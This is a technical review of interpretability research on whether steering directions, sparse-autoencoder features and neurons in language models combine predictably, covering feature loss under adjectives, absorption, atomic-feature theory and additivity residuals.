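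An activation of normal length can still point in an abnormal direction, so keeping its original length may not solve the whole problem. Ghasemi and colleagues preserve the length by rotating the activation towards the wanted directions instead of adding to it. They measured the gain in each requested tone on a ten-point scale and combined the gains into a number that is positive only if every tone improves. For one, two and three tones in Llama-3.2-3B, sums scored 2.52, 0.44 and −0.13, while rotation scored 2.76, 0.81 and 0.02. Rotation helped, but the gain still almost vanished at three tones. It did much better on personality traits, where the gain for two was 2.32, against 0.49 for sums. In the comparison by Gurgurov and colleagues, however, rotation averaged 48.2, slightly below constant sums.

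### Orthogonal directions can still interact

Two steering directions at right angles don't interfere with each other at the layer where they are added, but their effects may interact in later layers. Suppose a later unit adds the two coordinates of an activation, subtracts 5, and sets negative results to zero. Starting from $(0, 0)$, a push of 4 along either axis alone leaves the unit at 0, but both pushes together raise it to 3. The joint effect is therefore not the sum of the separate effects, even though the directions are orthogonal.

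Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found this kind of interaction in real models. They took the mean-difference direction for refusing a request and trained a second direction, at right angles to it, that also controlled refusal. Because the two are at right angles, removing one from the activations at a given layer cannot affect the other at that layer. In later layers, however, removing either direction weakened the other.

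Their stricter condition, *representational independence*, requires that removing one direction leaves the expression of the other unchanged at every layer they examine. They trained for this condition and found several directions that barely affected each other and still controlled refusal. Removing more of these directions at once had a larger effect on refusal, though each additional direction added less. Removing several ordinary mean-difference directions from different layers did not increase the effect in this way.

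These directions all concern one behaviour, so they were more likely to interact than "German" and "concise" are. The experiments also removed directions instead of adding them. Even so, they show that a cosine similarity of zero doesn't guarantee that two codes will combine without interfering. A better check is to add one direction, run the model, and measure whether later layers still express the other as strongly as before.

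### Directions with the wrong label

A sum can also fail because one of its parts never represented the labelled behaviour. Gao and colleagues' directions for "expected" tracked an answer letter, so they would not have combined properly as a meaning at any strength. Kang and colleagues' conciseness direction may have a similar problem. One prompt in each pair had an extra instruction at the end, and they took the activations at the last position before the answer, so the difference could partly represent "the prompt ends with an instruction about style".

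The recipe alone can't settle this, because the mean includes any consistent difference between the two sets of examples. A useful check is whether the direction also tracks the behaviour without steering. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, which introduced a widely used version of the recipe in 2024, includes this check. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), the similarity between a direction and the activation at a token predicted whether the behaviour was present at that token. Unlike successful steering alone, this result is evidence that the direction carries the right information.

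A wrong label, an overlap and an excessive push need different fixes. If the push was too large, reducing the strengths should help. If the directions overlap, measuring their side effects should make it possible to correct for the overlap. If a label is wrong, the direction should already fail in new settings when used alone, as van der Weij and colleagues' sycophancy direction may have done.

### One rule for all pairs, or a rule for each

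When a trained rule succeeds where a sum failed, the parts may have been sound and the sum the wrong way to combine them, or the training may have supplied the combination itself. These two cases can look the same on the combinations used in training, as Radevski and colleagues showed in an experiment with the smaller Qwen3-4B. They started the joining token as a copy of the word "and" and trained it with or without a penalty for resembling the behaviour tokens. Both versions scored 94.2% on pairs used in training. On held-out pairs, the version with the penalty scored 70.8% and the one without it scored 55.2%, not far above the 49.7% for behaviour tokens with no joining token.

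The version with the penalty had learned something that applied to new behaviours, and so had the Qwen3-8B joining token, which raised accuracy on held-out pairs from 62.1% to 76.9%. The behaviour tokens were frozen, and the same joining token was used for every pair. It also worked on triples, although it was trained only on pairs. This is good evidence that the behaviour tokens were usable parts that needed a better rule for combining them. But with four behaviours in the larger Qwen3-14B, accuracy fell to 53.5%, compared with 64.4% for written instructions, and changing the order of the tokens could change accuracy by 60 percentage points on average.

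The jointly trained gates offer weaker evidence, because each of the 126 pairs had its own training and only the test questions were new. In effect, the method has a table of rules with one row per pair, and we have already seen that a table can make almost any code compositional. The separately trained gates do test held-out combinations. They scored 64.8, about 15 points above constant strengths, by adapting to the context without any training on the pair. Joint training added another 18 points, but that gain can't show whether the directions were ready to combine beforehand.

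The directions may still matter to the joint result, since training could change only how far the model moved along them. This could be tested by training gates jointly on random directions of the same length. If those scored close to 82.5, most of the result would be due to the gates. If they scored far lower, the labelled directions must have contributed something that the gates couldn't, though getting that contribution might still require a separate rule for each pair.

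## Whether sparse-autoencoder features survive combination

Researchers test trained new words and steering directions by putting them into a model and looking at what it writes. With sparse autoencoders (SAEs), they can instead give the model an ordinary phrase and check which features become active. Bolik and colleagues did this with 200 nouns, and many of the features that were active for a noun alone were no longer active when an adjective came before it.

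### The yellow-shovel test

Let $S(\text{shovel})$ be the set of features that are active on the word "shovel", whatever their strengths. If adding a compatible adjective only adds information, then

$$S(\text{yellow shovel}) \approx S(\text{yellow}) \cup S(\text{shovel})$$

where the union on the right contains every feature that is in either set. The strengths may change, but no feature should switch off. Bolik and colleagues measured how far this fails by the share of the noun's features that are lost:

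$$R = \frac{|S(\text{shovel}) \setminus S(\text{yellow shovel})|}{|S(\text{shovel})|}$$

Suppose "shovel" has features for tools, digging, metal and gardens, and "yellow shovel" has features for tools, digging, yellow and toys. Two of the original four are missing, so $R$ is 50%.

They first checked whether an SAE could pass such a test at all. They made artificial activations in 50 dimensions from up to 100 known features, each active a fifth of the time and independently of the others. SAEs trained on these activations mostly passed. When two known features were active together, the SAE's active features matched the union with scores typically between 0.8 and 1. This also held in 1,000 dimensions with up to 5,000 known features, as long as the SAE was large enough. In a version that used directions from a real SAE, some very small SAEs also scored well, but these may have given many inputs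 the same few features.

For the real test, Bolik and colleagues put each noun in the sentence "This is a ...", first alone and then with one to five adjectives, such as words for colour, size or condition. They recorded the features on the noun in eight language models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. The noun typically lost between 20% and 60% of its features when adjectives were added. With one adjective, the loss was smaller in early layers and levelled off at around 50% in later ones. More adjectives increased the loss, but the first usually had the largest effect.

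The first adjective may have a large effect partly because it changes the grammar. In the starting sentence, "shovel" comes straight after "a", and in all the others it comes after an adjective. A feature for nouns that directly follow an article should switch off at the first adjective, and this would not count against any feature labelled "shovel". Bolik and colleagues counted all active features, whatever their labels, so their count could include features like this. Automatic descriptions of the lost features were slightly less accurate than descriptions of the features that remained, but the difference was small compared with the spread in each group. One could estimate the effect of grammar by starting from a phrase whose adjective adds little meaning, such as "a certain shovel", and replacing "certain" with "yellow".

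### SAEs that have to fail

A *top-k* SAE keeps the $k$ strongest features of each activation and sets the rest to zero, so it can't pass this test. If $k$ is 32 and the noun is one token, "shovel" has 32 active features both with and without "yellow". If five of the features for "yellow shovel" are new, five of the old ones must have dropped out, which makes $R$ about 16% even if the language model itself lost nothing.

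Bolik and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their SAEs for GPT-2 fix the number of active features, so this rule causes some of the loss there. Their SAEs for Gemma 3 and Mistral-7B let the number vary, but these also lost features.

### Where the lost features went

A feature missing at one layer may have been active at an earlier one. To check, Bolik and colleagues applied the SAE from the layer where a feature was lost to the same phrase's activations at earlier layers. In Gemma 3 270M, the smallest Gemma model, about 60% of the features lost in the middle layers had been active earlier, usually on the noun itself. The share was lower for features lost in early or late layers. In Llama 3.1 8B the share was roughly 40%, and in Mistral-7B it was roughly 80%, although few layers of Mistral had SAEs.

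The evidence suggests that the adjective didn't stop the model from computing many of the lost features. Bolik and colleagues infer that the model still uses them, but the evidence doesn't quite show this, because a feature that is active at layer 5 may have no influence on what happens after layer 12.

They also looked at how the features switched off. An SAE's encoder computes a value for each feature, called a *pre-activation*, and the feature becomes active only if this value is above a threshold. A strongly negative value would mean that the activation points away from the encoder's direction for that feature, as if being yellow counted against being a shovel. A value near zero would mean that the activation contains little evidence either way. In Gemma 3 270M, about 80% of the lost features that had been active earlier had pre-activations near zero on the noun, and few had negative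 ones. Llama was similar and GPT-2 showed no clear pattern, but in Mistral almost all the values were negative.

For Gemma, "near zero" included any activation up to the feature's own threshold, so a feature that fell from just above the threshold to just below it counted as lost, even though its activation may have barely changed. Comparing how strongly the features were active, not just whether they were active, would show how much of the loss came from such small drops.

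Overlap between directions might also cause losses, since superposition allows one feature to cancel part of another. Bolik and colleagues tested this by adding random mixtures of up to 2,000 SAE directions to the noun's activation, each scaled to the same length as the activation. In the Gemma models, mixtures with only positive strengths caused losses similar to those from real adjectives in some layers, mainly the early and middle ones. The losses from real adjectives, however, grew with depth. Overlap may therefore contribute to the losses, but it doesn't explain why they grow with depth.

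### Absorption

An SAE's feature for a general property can fail to activate on some inputs that have the property, because a more specific feature already includes its direction. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) traces this to the penalty that keeps the number of active features low. Let $s$ be a direction for "starts with S" and $t$ a direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The activation for "short" is $s + t$. An SAE could rebuild it with two features at strength 1, for a total strength of 2, or with one feature in the direction $(s+t)/\sqrt{2}$ at strength $\sqrt{2}$, for a total of about 1.41. Both options reconstruct the activation exactly, so the penalty favours the single feature, which has the lower total. The SAE then has a "starts with S" feature that is active for "sun" and "seven" but not for "short".

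Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four artificial features. When all four occurred independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly. When a specific feature occurred only together with a more general one, the SAE's version of the general feature switched off whenever the specific one was present, and the SAE's direction for the specific feature became a mixture of both. The other two features were unaffected.

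Chanin and colleagues found the same thing in Gemma-2-2B, with prompts that asked for a word's first letter. One feature seemed to detect words starting with S, but it was inactive for "short", and a feature for variants of that word was active instead. The direction of the "short" feature had only about a fifth of the usual similarity to "starts with S", but the feature was about five times as strong, so it contributed about the same amount. Switching off the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. Once the researchers removed the "starts with S" part from the feature's direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. The model therefore still had the first-letter information and used it, even though the obvious feature was inactive. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that other groups had released.

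Absorption can also produce readings near zero. In the example with $s$ and $t$, a simple encoder for the general feature would measure how far the activation reaches along $s - t$. For a word that contains $s$ but not $t$, the reading is 1. For "short" it is

$$(s - t) \cdot (s + t) = 1 - 1 = 0$$

although the activation contains just as much of $s$ as before. The readings that Bolik and colleagues found in Gemma therefore don't show that the noun's information had left the activation.

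They doubt that absorption is the main cause because their Gemma SAEs lost features in broadly the same pattern as the others, even though they were *Matryoshka* SAEs, which are known to reduce absorption. During training, a Matryoshka SAE has to rebuild each activation with a small part of its dictionary, and again with larger parts that contain the smaller ones. The smallest part has little room for specific features, so it has to keep general ones like "starts with S" active.

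The comparison is suggestive, but the Matryoshka SAEs were all trained on Gemma and the other SAEs were all trained on other models, so any difference could come from the language model. A better experiment would train both types on the same model, and could also separate common phrases from rare ones. A dictionary is more likely to have a feature for "red wine" than for "yellow shovel", so absorption should cause larger losses for "red wine".

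### Splitting and stored combinations

In *splitting*, a large SAE has several narrow features where a small one has a single broad feature. A feature for mathematics might become separate features for algebra and geometry. Chanin and colleagues found one feature for words starting with a lower-case "l" and another for a capital "L". They don't regard this as a serious problem, because a researcher can still find both and use them together. But splitting can affect the yellow-shovel test. If an SAE has one feature for garden shovels and another for toy shovels, adding "yellow" might activate the second instead of the first. The test would count this as a loss, though both features indicate that the object is a shovel.

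An SAE may also store a frequent combination as one feature. Suppose a model represents each picture in the earlier example, with its four colours and four shapes, as the sum of a colour direction and a shape direction, all of length 1 and at right angles. A dictionary with 8 parts rebuilds a red circle from two features, with a total strength of 2. A dictionary with all 16 combinations needs one feature, with a strength of 1.41. If the SAE has room for 16 entries, the sparsity penalty favours the lookup table, even though the model uses the parts code. Its features for "red circle" and "red square" would be as unrelated as any two entries, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model had no concept of red.

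The blog post *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* tested this idea with artificial data in two dimensions. A commenter argued that the features the SAE had found described the data better than the intended ones. For points spread evenly over a square, the principal directions are the diagonals, not the sides. The author agreed that the true features of the first dataset were not the intended ones, so the SAE wasn't learning composed features there. The same problem arises with real models, where nobody knows the true features. Showing that an SAE has merged two parts requires evidence from outside the SAE that they were separate.

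In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues (2025) trained second-level SAEs on the directions in another SAE's dictionary and found that these directions often break down into combinations of features from a smaller SAE. They also inserted features from large SAEs into small ones. Some improved the reconstructed activations, which means the small SAE had missed some information, while others could replace similar features it already had. They conclude that SAEs don't provide a complete list of indivisible features, and suggest that researchers might choose an SAE size to suit the task.

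A feature can have parts and still be a useful unit. We can break the meaning of "widow" into simpler meanings, but "widow" is still a word that combines with others. For the yellow-shovel test, it matters more whether the model uses the parts separately. A second-level SAE can't show this because it analyzes only the dictionary, not the model's processing.

### The case for atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that language models may have a fixed set of basic features after all, and that larger SAEs recover more of them. They compare an SAE to someone inventing a small vocabulary to describe the view from a window. If the view is always a tree by a sidewalk, the single word "sidewalktree" saves space. But to describe a tree on its own, this person would need a second word and would have to say "nosidewalk sidewalktree". A vocabulary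 of "tree" and "sidewalk" is no larger and describes the lone tree in one word. This favours separate words, as long as trees and sidewalks sometimes occur apart.

Their uniqueness theorem makes this precise. Suppose that each activation is an exact sum of directions from a dictionary of $M$ entries, that at most $K$ are active at once, and that the directions are distinct enough for the strengths to be recoverable from the sum. Suppose also that the features are *rich*, which roughly means that every set of $K$ features occurs together, with strengths that vary freely. Then:

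- any other dictionary with $M$ entries and at most $K$ active at once is the same dictionary in a different order
- no dictionary can describe all the activations exactly with fewer than $K$ active at once
- any dictionary with fewer than $M$ entries sometimes needs at least $2K$.

If $M$ is 1,000 and $K$ is 5, for example, removing even one entry means that some activation needs ten features instead of five.

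Richness is a strong assumption because it requires the features to combine freely. The absorption example violates it, since "short" never occurs without "starts with S". The theorem also doesn't exclude larger dictionaries. One with 1,001 entries could keep "tree" and "sidewalk", add "sidewalktree", and still never need more than five features at once. An SAE whose penalty depends on the average total strength could do better with the extra entry. Peng and colleagues have a separate theorem for hierarchies, under which a large enough SAE will have features that are active on nearly the same inputs as the general feature and each specific one. Its conditions include that the strengths vary widely and that the SAE allows the right number of active features.

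A further theorem predicts that even an SAE too small to hold every basic feature will recover the most common ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features and counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. In SAEs with 4,096 features, 72.6% of the directions for one model and 69.4% for the other had a match in every larger SAE. When they compared SAEs trained on different collections of text, between 26% and 59% of the directions matched. For principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions in which data vary most, the median match rate was 1% and the maximum was 15%.

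They also found a lost general feature that came back. The table shows how often the feature for texts beginning with "a" was active on texts with four different openings, in SAEs of three sizes.

| Features in the SAE | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle SAE, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" had replaced the general "a" feature, and each contained part of the "a" direction. The largest SAE had both the general and the specific features. Size may not be the reason, because the largest SAE could use 128 features per text and the smallest only 32. When Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller SAEs as many active features as the largest, the dip disappeared, which suggests that too tight a limit had caused it. Chanin and colleagues found that changing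 the size or the sparsity was not enough to remove absorption, but they studied activations from ordinary language models and mostly used SAEs with 16,000 or 65,000 features.

Other work seems to contradict the theory. Peng and colleagues cite two studies, by Paulo and Belrose and by Fel and others, in which SAEs learned different features when only the random seed changed. The seed determines the starting values, so the data and the language model can't have caused the difference. The theory and these findings could both be true if SAEs agree on common features and differ on rare ones. Peng and colleagues found that more common features were more likely to persist across sizes, and their theorem guarantees only the most common ones. But then finding a feature in one SAE is weak evidence that it belongs to the model. The evidence would be stronger if the feature reappeared with another seed.

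### A fault of the dictionary or a fact about the model

Peng and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Bolik and colleagues because the two studies measure different kinds of survival. A direction can appear in the dictionaries of six SAEs and still be inactive for "yellow shovel" in all of them. Peng and colleagues also used top-k SAEs, which would fail the yellow-shovel test by construction. As a next step, Peng and colleagues suggest testing the theory on language model activations.

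The main disagreement is about what a lost feature means. If the loss comes from the dictionary, the model still represents the shovel, but the SAE encodes it with different features. The "short" example is the best evidence that this happens, because Chanin and colleagues showed that the model still used the missing information. If the loss comes from the model, the adjective changed what the model represents. That would not always be a mistake. A yellow shovel is more likely to be a beach toy than a steel garden tool, so a feature for metal perhaps should switch off. Later layers also have to help predict the next word and may no longer need all the information about the noun, which would fit the larger losses there.

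One could separate these explanations without using an SAE's features by training a probe to tell "shovel" from other nouns when they have no adjectives, then testing it on "yellow shovel" at the layer where the features disappeared. If the probe still works, the information is there in much the same form, and the SAE has missed it. One could then remove the direction the probe uses and check whether the model still continues sensibly after a question in the text about what the yellow object is for. If it doesn't, the model relied on that direction. If the probe fails on "yellow shovel", the model has probably changed how it represents the noun, and a better dictionary of fixed directions would not recover the old features.

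A different kind of dictionary gives some support to the first explanation. In *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) chose the concepts in advance and gave each one its own set of ten numbers, used wherever the concept occurred. They trained the decoder on about 1,500 captions, as encoded for the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5. In some scenes, such as a girl on horseback with a gun, the training captions never combined blond hair with blue eyes. The researchers took blue-eyed characters with brown hair in those scenes and replaced the code for brown hair with the code for blond hair. All of the more than 50 pictures they inspected showed blond hair.

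This dictionary could not store "blond hair with blue eyes" as one unit, and its parts worked in a new combination. But hair colour may be an easy case, as El Harzli and colleagues say, and the edits sometimes changed other things in the picture. The captions had also passed only through the text encoder, so we can't infer from this result what happens to "shovel" deep inside a language model.

### Neurons instead of a learned dictionary

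Researchers can also avoid faults in the dictionary by studying a language model's *neurons*, the hidden units in its MLP blocks. These are part of the model itself, so no second network is needed to find them. Many researchers had given up on neurons because a single one often responds to several unrelated things.

Several works in 2026 argued for going back to neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with SAE features. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that networks don't pack unrelated concepts together arbitrarily, and that researchers had misread the classic examples of such packing. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and estimates that about 90% of neurons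 have one main job if positive and negative activations are counted separately. A technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that neurons are sparse, easy to describe briefly, and predictable.

Whether larger models are sparser depends on whether one counts the share of neurons they need or the number. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to leave their predictions almost unchanged. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons grew about twentyfold. Explaining one token in a large model would therefore involve a smaller share of the model but many more neurons than in a small one.

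Anthropic's work is the most directly related to composition. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to the model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking program and the other about the author of a Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds "John", for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. An automatic description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention the name. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

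The "John" neuron makes the same contribution in two very different settings, as a reusable code should. It also shows why the choice of label matters, because a label based on its inputs would make the neuron look like an accident. But a low rate of mixed contributions doesn't show that neurons keep their contributions in new combinations. A neuron could add one clear concept for "shovel" and a different one for "yellow shovel" without ever adding two at once. Repeating the yellow-shovel test with neurons would check this directly. Researchers would still have to decide when a neuron counts as active, but they could no longer blame SAE training if a neuron was active for "shovel" and not for "yellow shovel".

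## Whether the effects of features add up

An SAE's decoder adds the directions of its active features, but the features' effects on the model's output may not add up, because the model's later layers are not linear. Researchers have measured how far these effects are from additive.

### How later layers break the sum

The *interaction* of two changes to an activation is the difference between their joint effect and the sum of their separate effects. For two changes $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, and an output that varies smoothly with the activation, it equals

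$$\delta_1^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_2$$

where $\bar{H}$ is a grid of numbers for how sharply the output curves along each pair of directions, averaged over the region between the activations. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove this for one component of a model and everything that bypasses it, and the same algebra applies to two features. The interaction is zero if the later layers are linear over that region, which is why every vector composes in a linear system. It can also be zero in a curved region, if the output doesn't curve along that particular pair of directions. Some pairs of features may therefore add almost exactly while others in the same layer interact strongly.

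In real models, interactions can be large enough to change which parts look important. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested GPT-2 Medium on completing a sentence with the correct one of two names. They ranked the model's attention heads, which move information between positions, first by the effect of removing each head's information from a normal run and then by the effect of restoring it to a corrupted run. If effects added, the two rankings would be identical, but their correlation was only 0.15. In GPT-2 Small, some heads matter little when researchers remove them alone but take over the task when other heads are missing.

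*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) describes one way this kind of compensation works. In Gemma-2-9B, two neurons carry about half of the signal for whether a statement is true, and a later neuron normally works against them. As the researchers weakened the signal and then reversed it, the later neuron's contribution to the right verdict rose from −2.1 to 3.9. This neuron had been responding to the signal all along, rather than switching on to repair the damage. Its contribution depends on the signal's strength, so no single number can describe it.

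### Keeping some features and removing others

Ma and colleagues measured interactions between SAE features, mainly in Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one layer and position, then kept or removed them in different combinations. If $S$ is the set of features they kept, the edited activation is

$$h(S) = h_0 + \sum_{i \in S} f_i d_i$$

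where $f_i$ is a feature's strength, $d_i$ is its direction, and $h_0$ is everything else in the activation, including whatever the SAE failed to rebuild. Keeping all 16 features gives back the original activation exactly. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, explain why this matters. If one replaced the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, the effect of removing a feature would be mixed up with the effect of the reconstruction error.

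The researchers ran the rest of the model on each edited activation and recorded one number, $g(S)$. For subject-verb agreement, this was the correct verb's lead over the wrong one. The other five behaviours were copying a name, choosing a pronoun, recalling a fact, picking the right one of two names, and comparing numbers.

Sixteen features have 65,536 possible subsets, so the researchers sampled 384 for each prompt. They used 256 of these to fit a prediction with a constant and one number per feature,

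$$a(S) = \theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \theta_i$$

and tested it on the other 128. The *SAE additivity residual* is the share of the variance in behaviour that the best prediction of this kind leaves unexplained:

$$\mathrm{SAR}_1 = \frac{\text{mean of } (g(S) - a(S))^2}{\text{variance of } g(S)}$$

We can compute it by hand for two features, A and B, with all four subsets equally likely. In the "sum" case, A adds 1 to the response and B adds 2. In the AND case, the response is 1 only if both features are present, and in the exclusive-or case, it is 1 only if exactly one is present. Each of the first four rows lists the response, followed by the best prediction from single-feature effects.

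| Features kept | Sum | AND | Exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 / 0 | 0 / −0.25 | 0 / 0.5 |
| A only | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0.25 | 1 / 0.5 |
| B only | 2 / 2 | 0 / 0.25 | 1 / 0.5 |
| Both | 3 / 3 | 1 / 0.75 | 0 / 0.5 |
| Mean squared error | 0 | 1/16 | 1/4 |
| Variance of the response | 5/4 | 3/16 | 1/4 |
| Residual | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |

For AND, the best additive prediction is off by 0.25 in every case. For exclusive-or, adding A raises the response when B is absent and lowers it when B is present, so A's average effect is zero. The same is true of B, so the best additive prediction is a constant.

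The residual is also 1/3 when either feature produces the effect by itself, so we can't use it to tell whether both features are needed or either one is enough. And a high residual doesn't mean that the features fail to compose, since AND and exclusive-or are regular rules.

### Rotations of the same features

If the later layers were nearly linear, any set of vectors would have a low residual. To control for this, Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 contributions $f_i d_i$ with 16 mixtures of them that span the same space and have the same total. With three contributions $a$, $b$ and $c$, one such set of mixtures is

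$$\tfrac{1}{3}(-a + 2b + 2c), \quad \tfrac{1}{3}(2a - b + 2c), \quad \tfrac{1}{3}(2a + 2b - c)$$

Each new set also adds up to $a + b + c$, so keeping or removing the whole set gives the same activation as doing so with the old set. The new sets are *rotations* of the old one, because the mixing numbers form a rotation matrix. The space, the total and the later layers stay the same, so any difference in the residual between the old set and a new one must come from how they divide up the space.

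The researchers used eight random rotations per prompt and 100 prompts for each of the 18 combinations of model and behaviour. The SAE features had a lower median residual than the random rotations in all 18 combinations. The table shows five of these, including the two with the smallest differences.

| Model and behaviour | SAE features | Rotations | Prompts where the SAE beat the median rotation |
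|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, verb agreement | 0.0218 | 0.1196 | 100% |
| Llama, comparing numbers | 0.0630 | 0.1776 | 100% |
| Gemma, copying a name | 0.0410 | 0.0833 | 98% |
| Gemma, picking the right name | 0.0213 | 0.0240 | 66% |
| Mistral, comparing numbers | 0.0646 | 0.0656 | 54% |

This is good evidence that the SAE's directions give a simpler account of the model's behaviour than random mixtures of the same contributions do. It is stronger evidence than the usual scores provide, since Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with partly random directions scored nearly as well as fully trained ones. But the rotations should be easier to beat than those SAEs, which still learned some of their parts from data. A harder test would measure the additivity residual of an SAE with frozen random directions.

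Removing the rotated mixtures also produces less natural activations. Removing SAE features leaves each of the 16 at full strength or at zero. In the example with three contributions, removing the first mixture raises $a$ to a third above its original strength. With 16 features and a random rotation, about a third of the features typically end up above their original strength or below zero. Some of the gap may therefore come from activations that ordinary text would not produce. Even if none of it does, beating random mixtures doesn't show that the SAE has found the only good set of directions, or the best one.

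### How far the effects were from adding

The residual was positive in all 57 combinations of model, layer and behaviour that Ma and colleagues tested, so the effects never added up exactly. When they replaced the behaviour with an output that was linear in the activation, the residual fell to zero apart from rounding error. For the actual behaviours, the effects often came close to adding up. At the three models' main layers, the median residual ranged from 0.015 to 0.082, so single-feature effects explained 92% to 98% of the variance. These values are approximate, since drawing new random subsets typically changed a prompt's residual by about 14%.

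Halving the size of each removal lowered the residual in eight of nine cases. This fits the general rule that small changes look more additive than large ones. *Transformer Field Theory* (2026) also reports that a model's response is close to linear only within a limited range of small changes.

The researchers then added a term for each pair of features, which applies when both are present. These pairwise terms would reduce the residual to zero for AND and exclusive-or. In the real models, they improved the predicted ranking of held-out subsets in all 18 combinations and raised the average rank correlation from 0.978 to 0.996. The subset with the highest predicted response fell short of the best one by an average of 2.7% of the full range with single-feature effects alone, and 0.5% with pairwise terms added.

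Adding terms can improve predictions just by making them more flexible. To check for this, the researchers replaced the 120 pairs with 120 randomly chosen triples, and the predictions were worse in all 18 combinations. So the pairs capture something that an equal number of arbitrary terms doesn't.

### Adding steering features on MMLU-Pro

The effects were much less additive in a steering experiment. Ma and colleagues took 16 SAE features for Llama-3.1 8B from *CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025). *CorrSteer* selected the feature in each layer whose activity correlated best with correct answers, and set its steering strength to its average activity when the model was right. Ma and colleagues switched the 16 features on and off in 1,024 combinations and measured the model's accuracy with each combination on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers 14 subjects.

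Single-feature effects explained only about 36% of the variance in accuracy (residual 0.6424). Adding pairwise terms raised this to 61% (residual 0.3891) and increased the rank correlation from 0.59 to 0.78.

One likely reason is that the steering features were spread over layers 12 to 30, while the features in the removal experiment were all in one layer. A feature added at layer 12 changes the input to every later layer, including the layers where the other features are added. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that strengthening one feature made other features in the same or later layers more active, in a pattern that was stable across inputs.

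Measuring accuracy can also make features appear to interact when their effects on the scores add perfectly. Suppose the right option trails the leading wrong one by 3 points, and two features each raise its score by 2. Neither feature changes the answer alone, but both together do, so the result is an AND in accuracy, with a residual of 1/3. Averaging over 1,400 questions reduces this effect, but the removal experiment avoided it entirely by measuring scores directly.

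The features may also have had little effect. Cho and colleagues kept only the features that improved the model's performance on MMLU-Pro, which left 5 of 31 for this Llama model. The residual is a share of the variance, so it can be large even when accuracy barely differs between combinations. For these reasons, the gap between 0.64 and the much lower residuals in the removal experiment doesn't show that adding features is inherently less predictable than removing them.

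Adding pairwise terms reduced the residual from 0.92 to 0.57 in chemistry, but raised it from 0.77 to 0.93 in law. It also rose in maths, physics, economics and, very slightly, psychology. The best possible pairwise prediction can't be worse than the best single-feature one, because setting all the pairwise terms to zero gives the single-feature prediction. The increases must therefore come from errors in estimating 137 numbers from 512 combinations. In a smaller sample of combinations, the single-feature residual rose from 0.26 with 6 features to 0.79 with 20, though not steadily.

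### What a low residual leaves open

Residuals are usually lower in later layers. For copying a name in Mistral, the residual fell from 0.177 at layer 8 to 0.020 at layer 24. At least part of this trend has nothing to do with the SAE, because the residual fell between early and late layers in eight of nine comparisons for SAE features and eight of nine for rotations. A later layer has less of the model after it, so there is less nonlinear computation to make effects interact. A lower residual in a later layer therefore does not by itself show that the layer's features compose better. Comparing SAE features with rotations at the same layer avoids this problem, and the SAE features had the lower residual in all 33 such comparisons.

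A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a low residual either. Ma and colleagues compared six SAEs at one layer of Gemma-3 1B, and counted how often the single-feature prediction got the direction of a change in behaviour wrong. Prompts with a higher residual had more of these mistakes, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.43 for three behaviours, while the correlations for reconstruction error were between −0.11 and −0.01. The comparison favours the residual, because the researchers used the same predictions to compute the residual and count the mistakes. Still, there is a good reason for reconstruction to be a poor guide, because it measures how closely the sum of all the features matches one activation, while the residual depends on how later layers respond when some features are missing.

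A low residual also doesn't show that a feature's label is right, because the calculation doesn't use the labels. Shuffling the labels of the 16 features wouldn't change the residual. A feature labelled "formal" that really tracked long words could add perfectly with the others. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore ask for separate evidence for a label. The label should predict when the feature is active on new texts, including texts that nearly fit the description but shouldn't activate it.

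The researchers also fitted the features' effects separately for every prompt. A feature could raise the score of "are" by 2 in one prompt and lower it by 1 in another, and the residual could still be zero in both. They tested new subsets but kept the rest of the prompt the same. The residual therefore tests whether features add within one context. In a reusable code, a feature's contribution must also stay the same across contexts.

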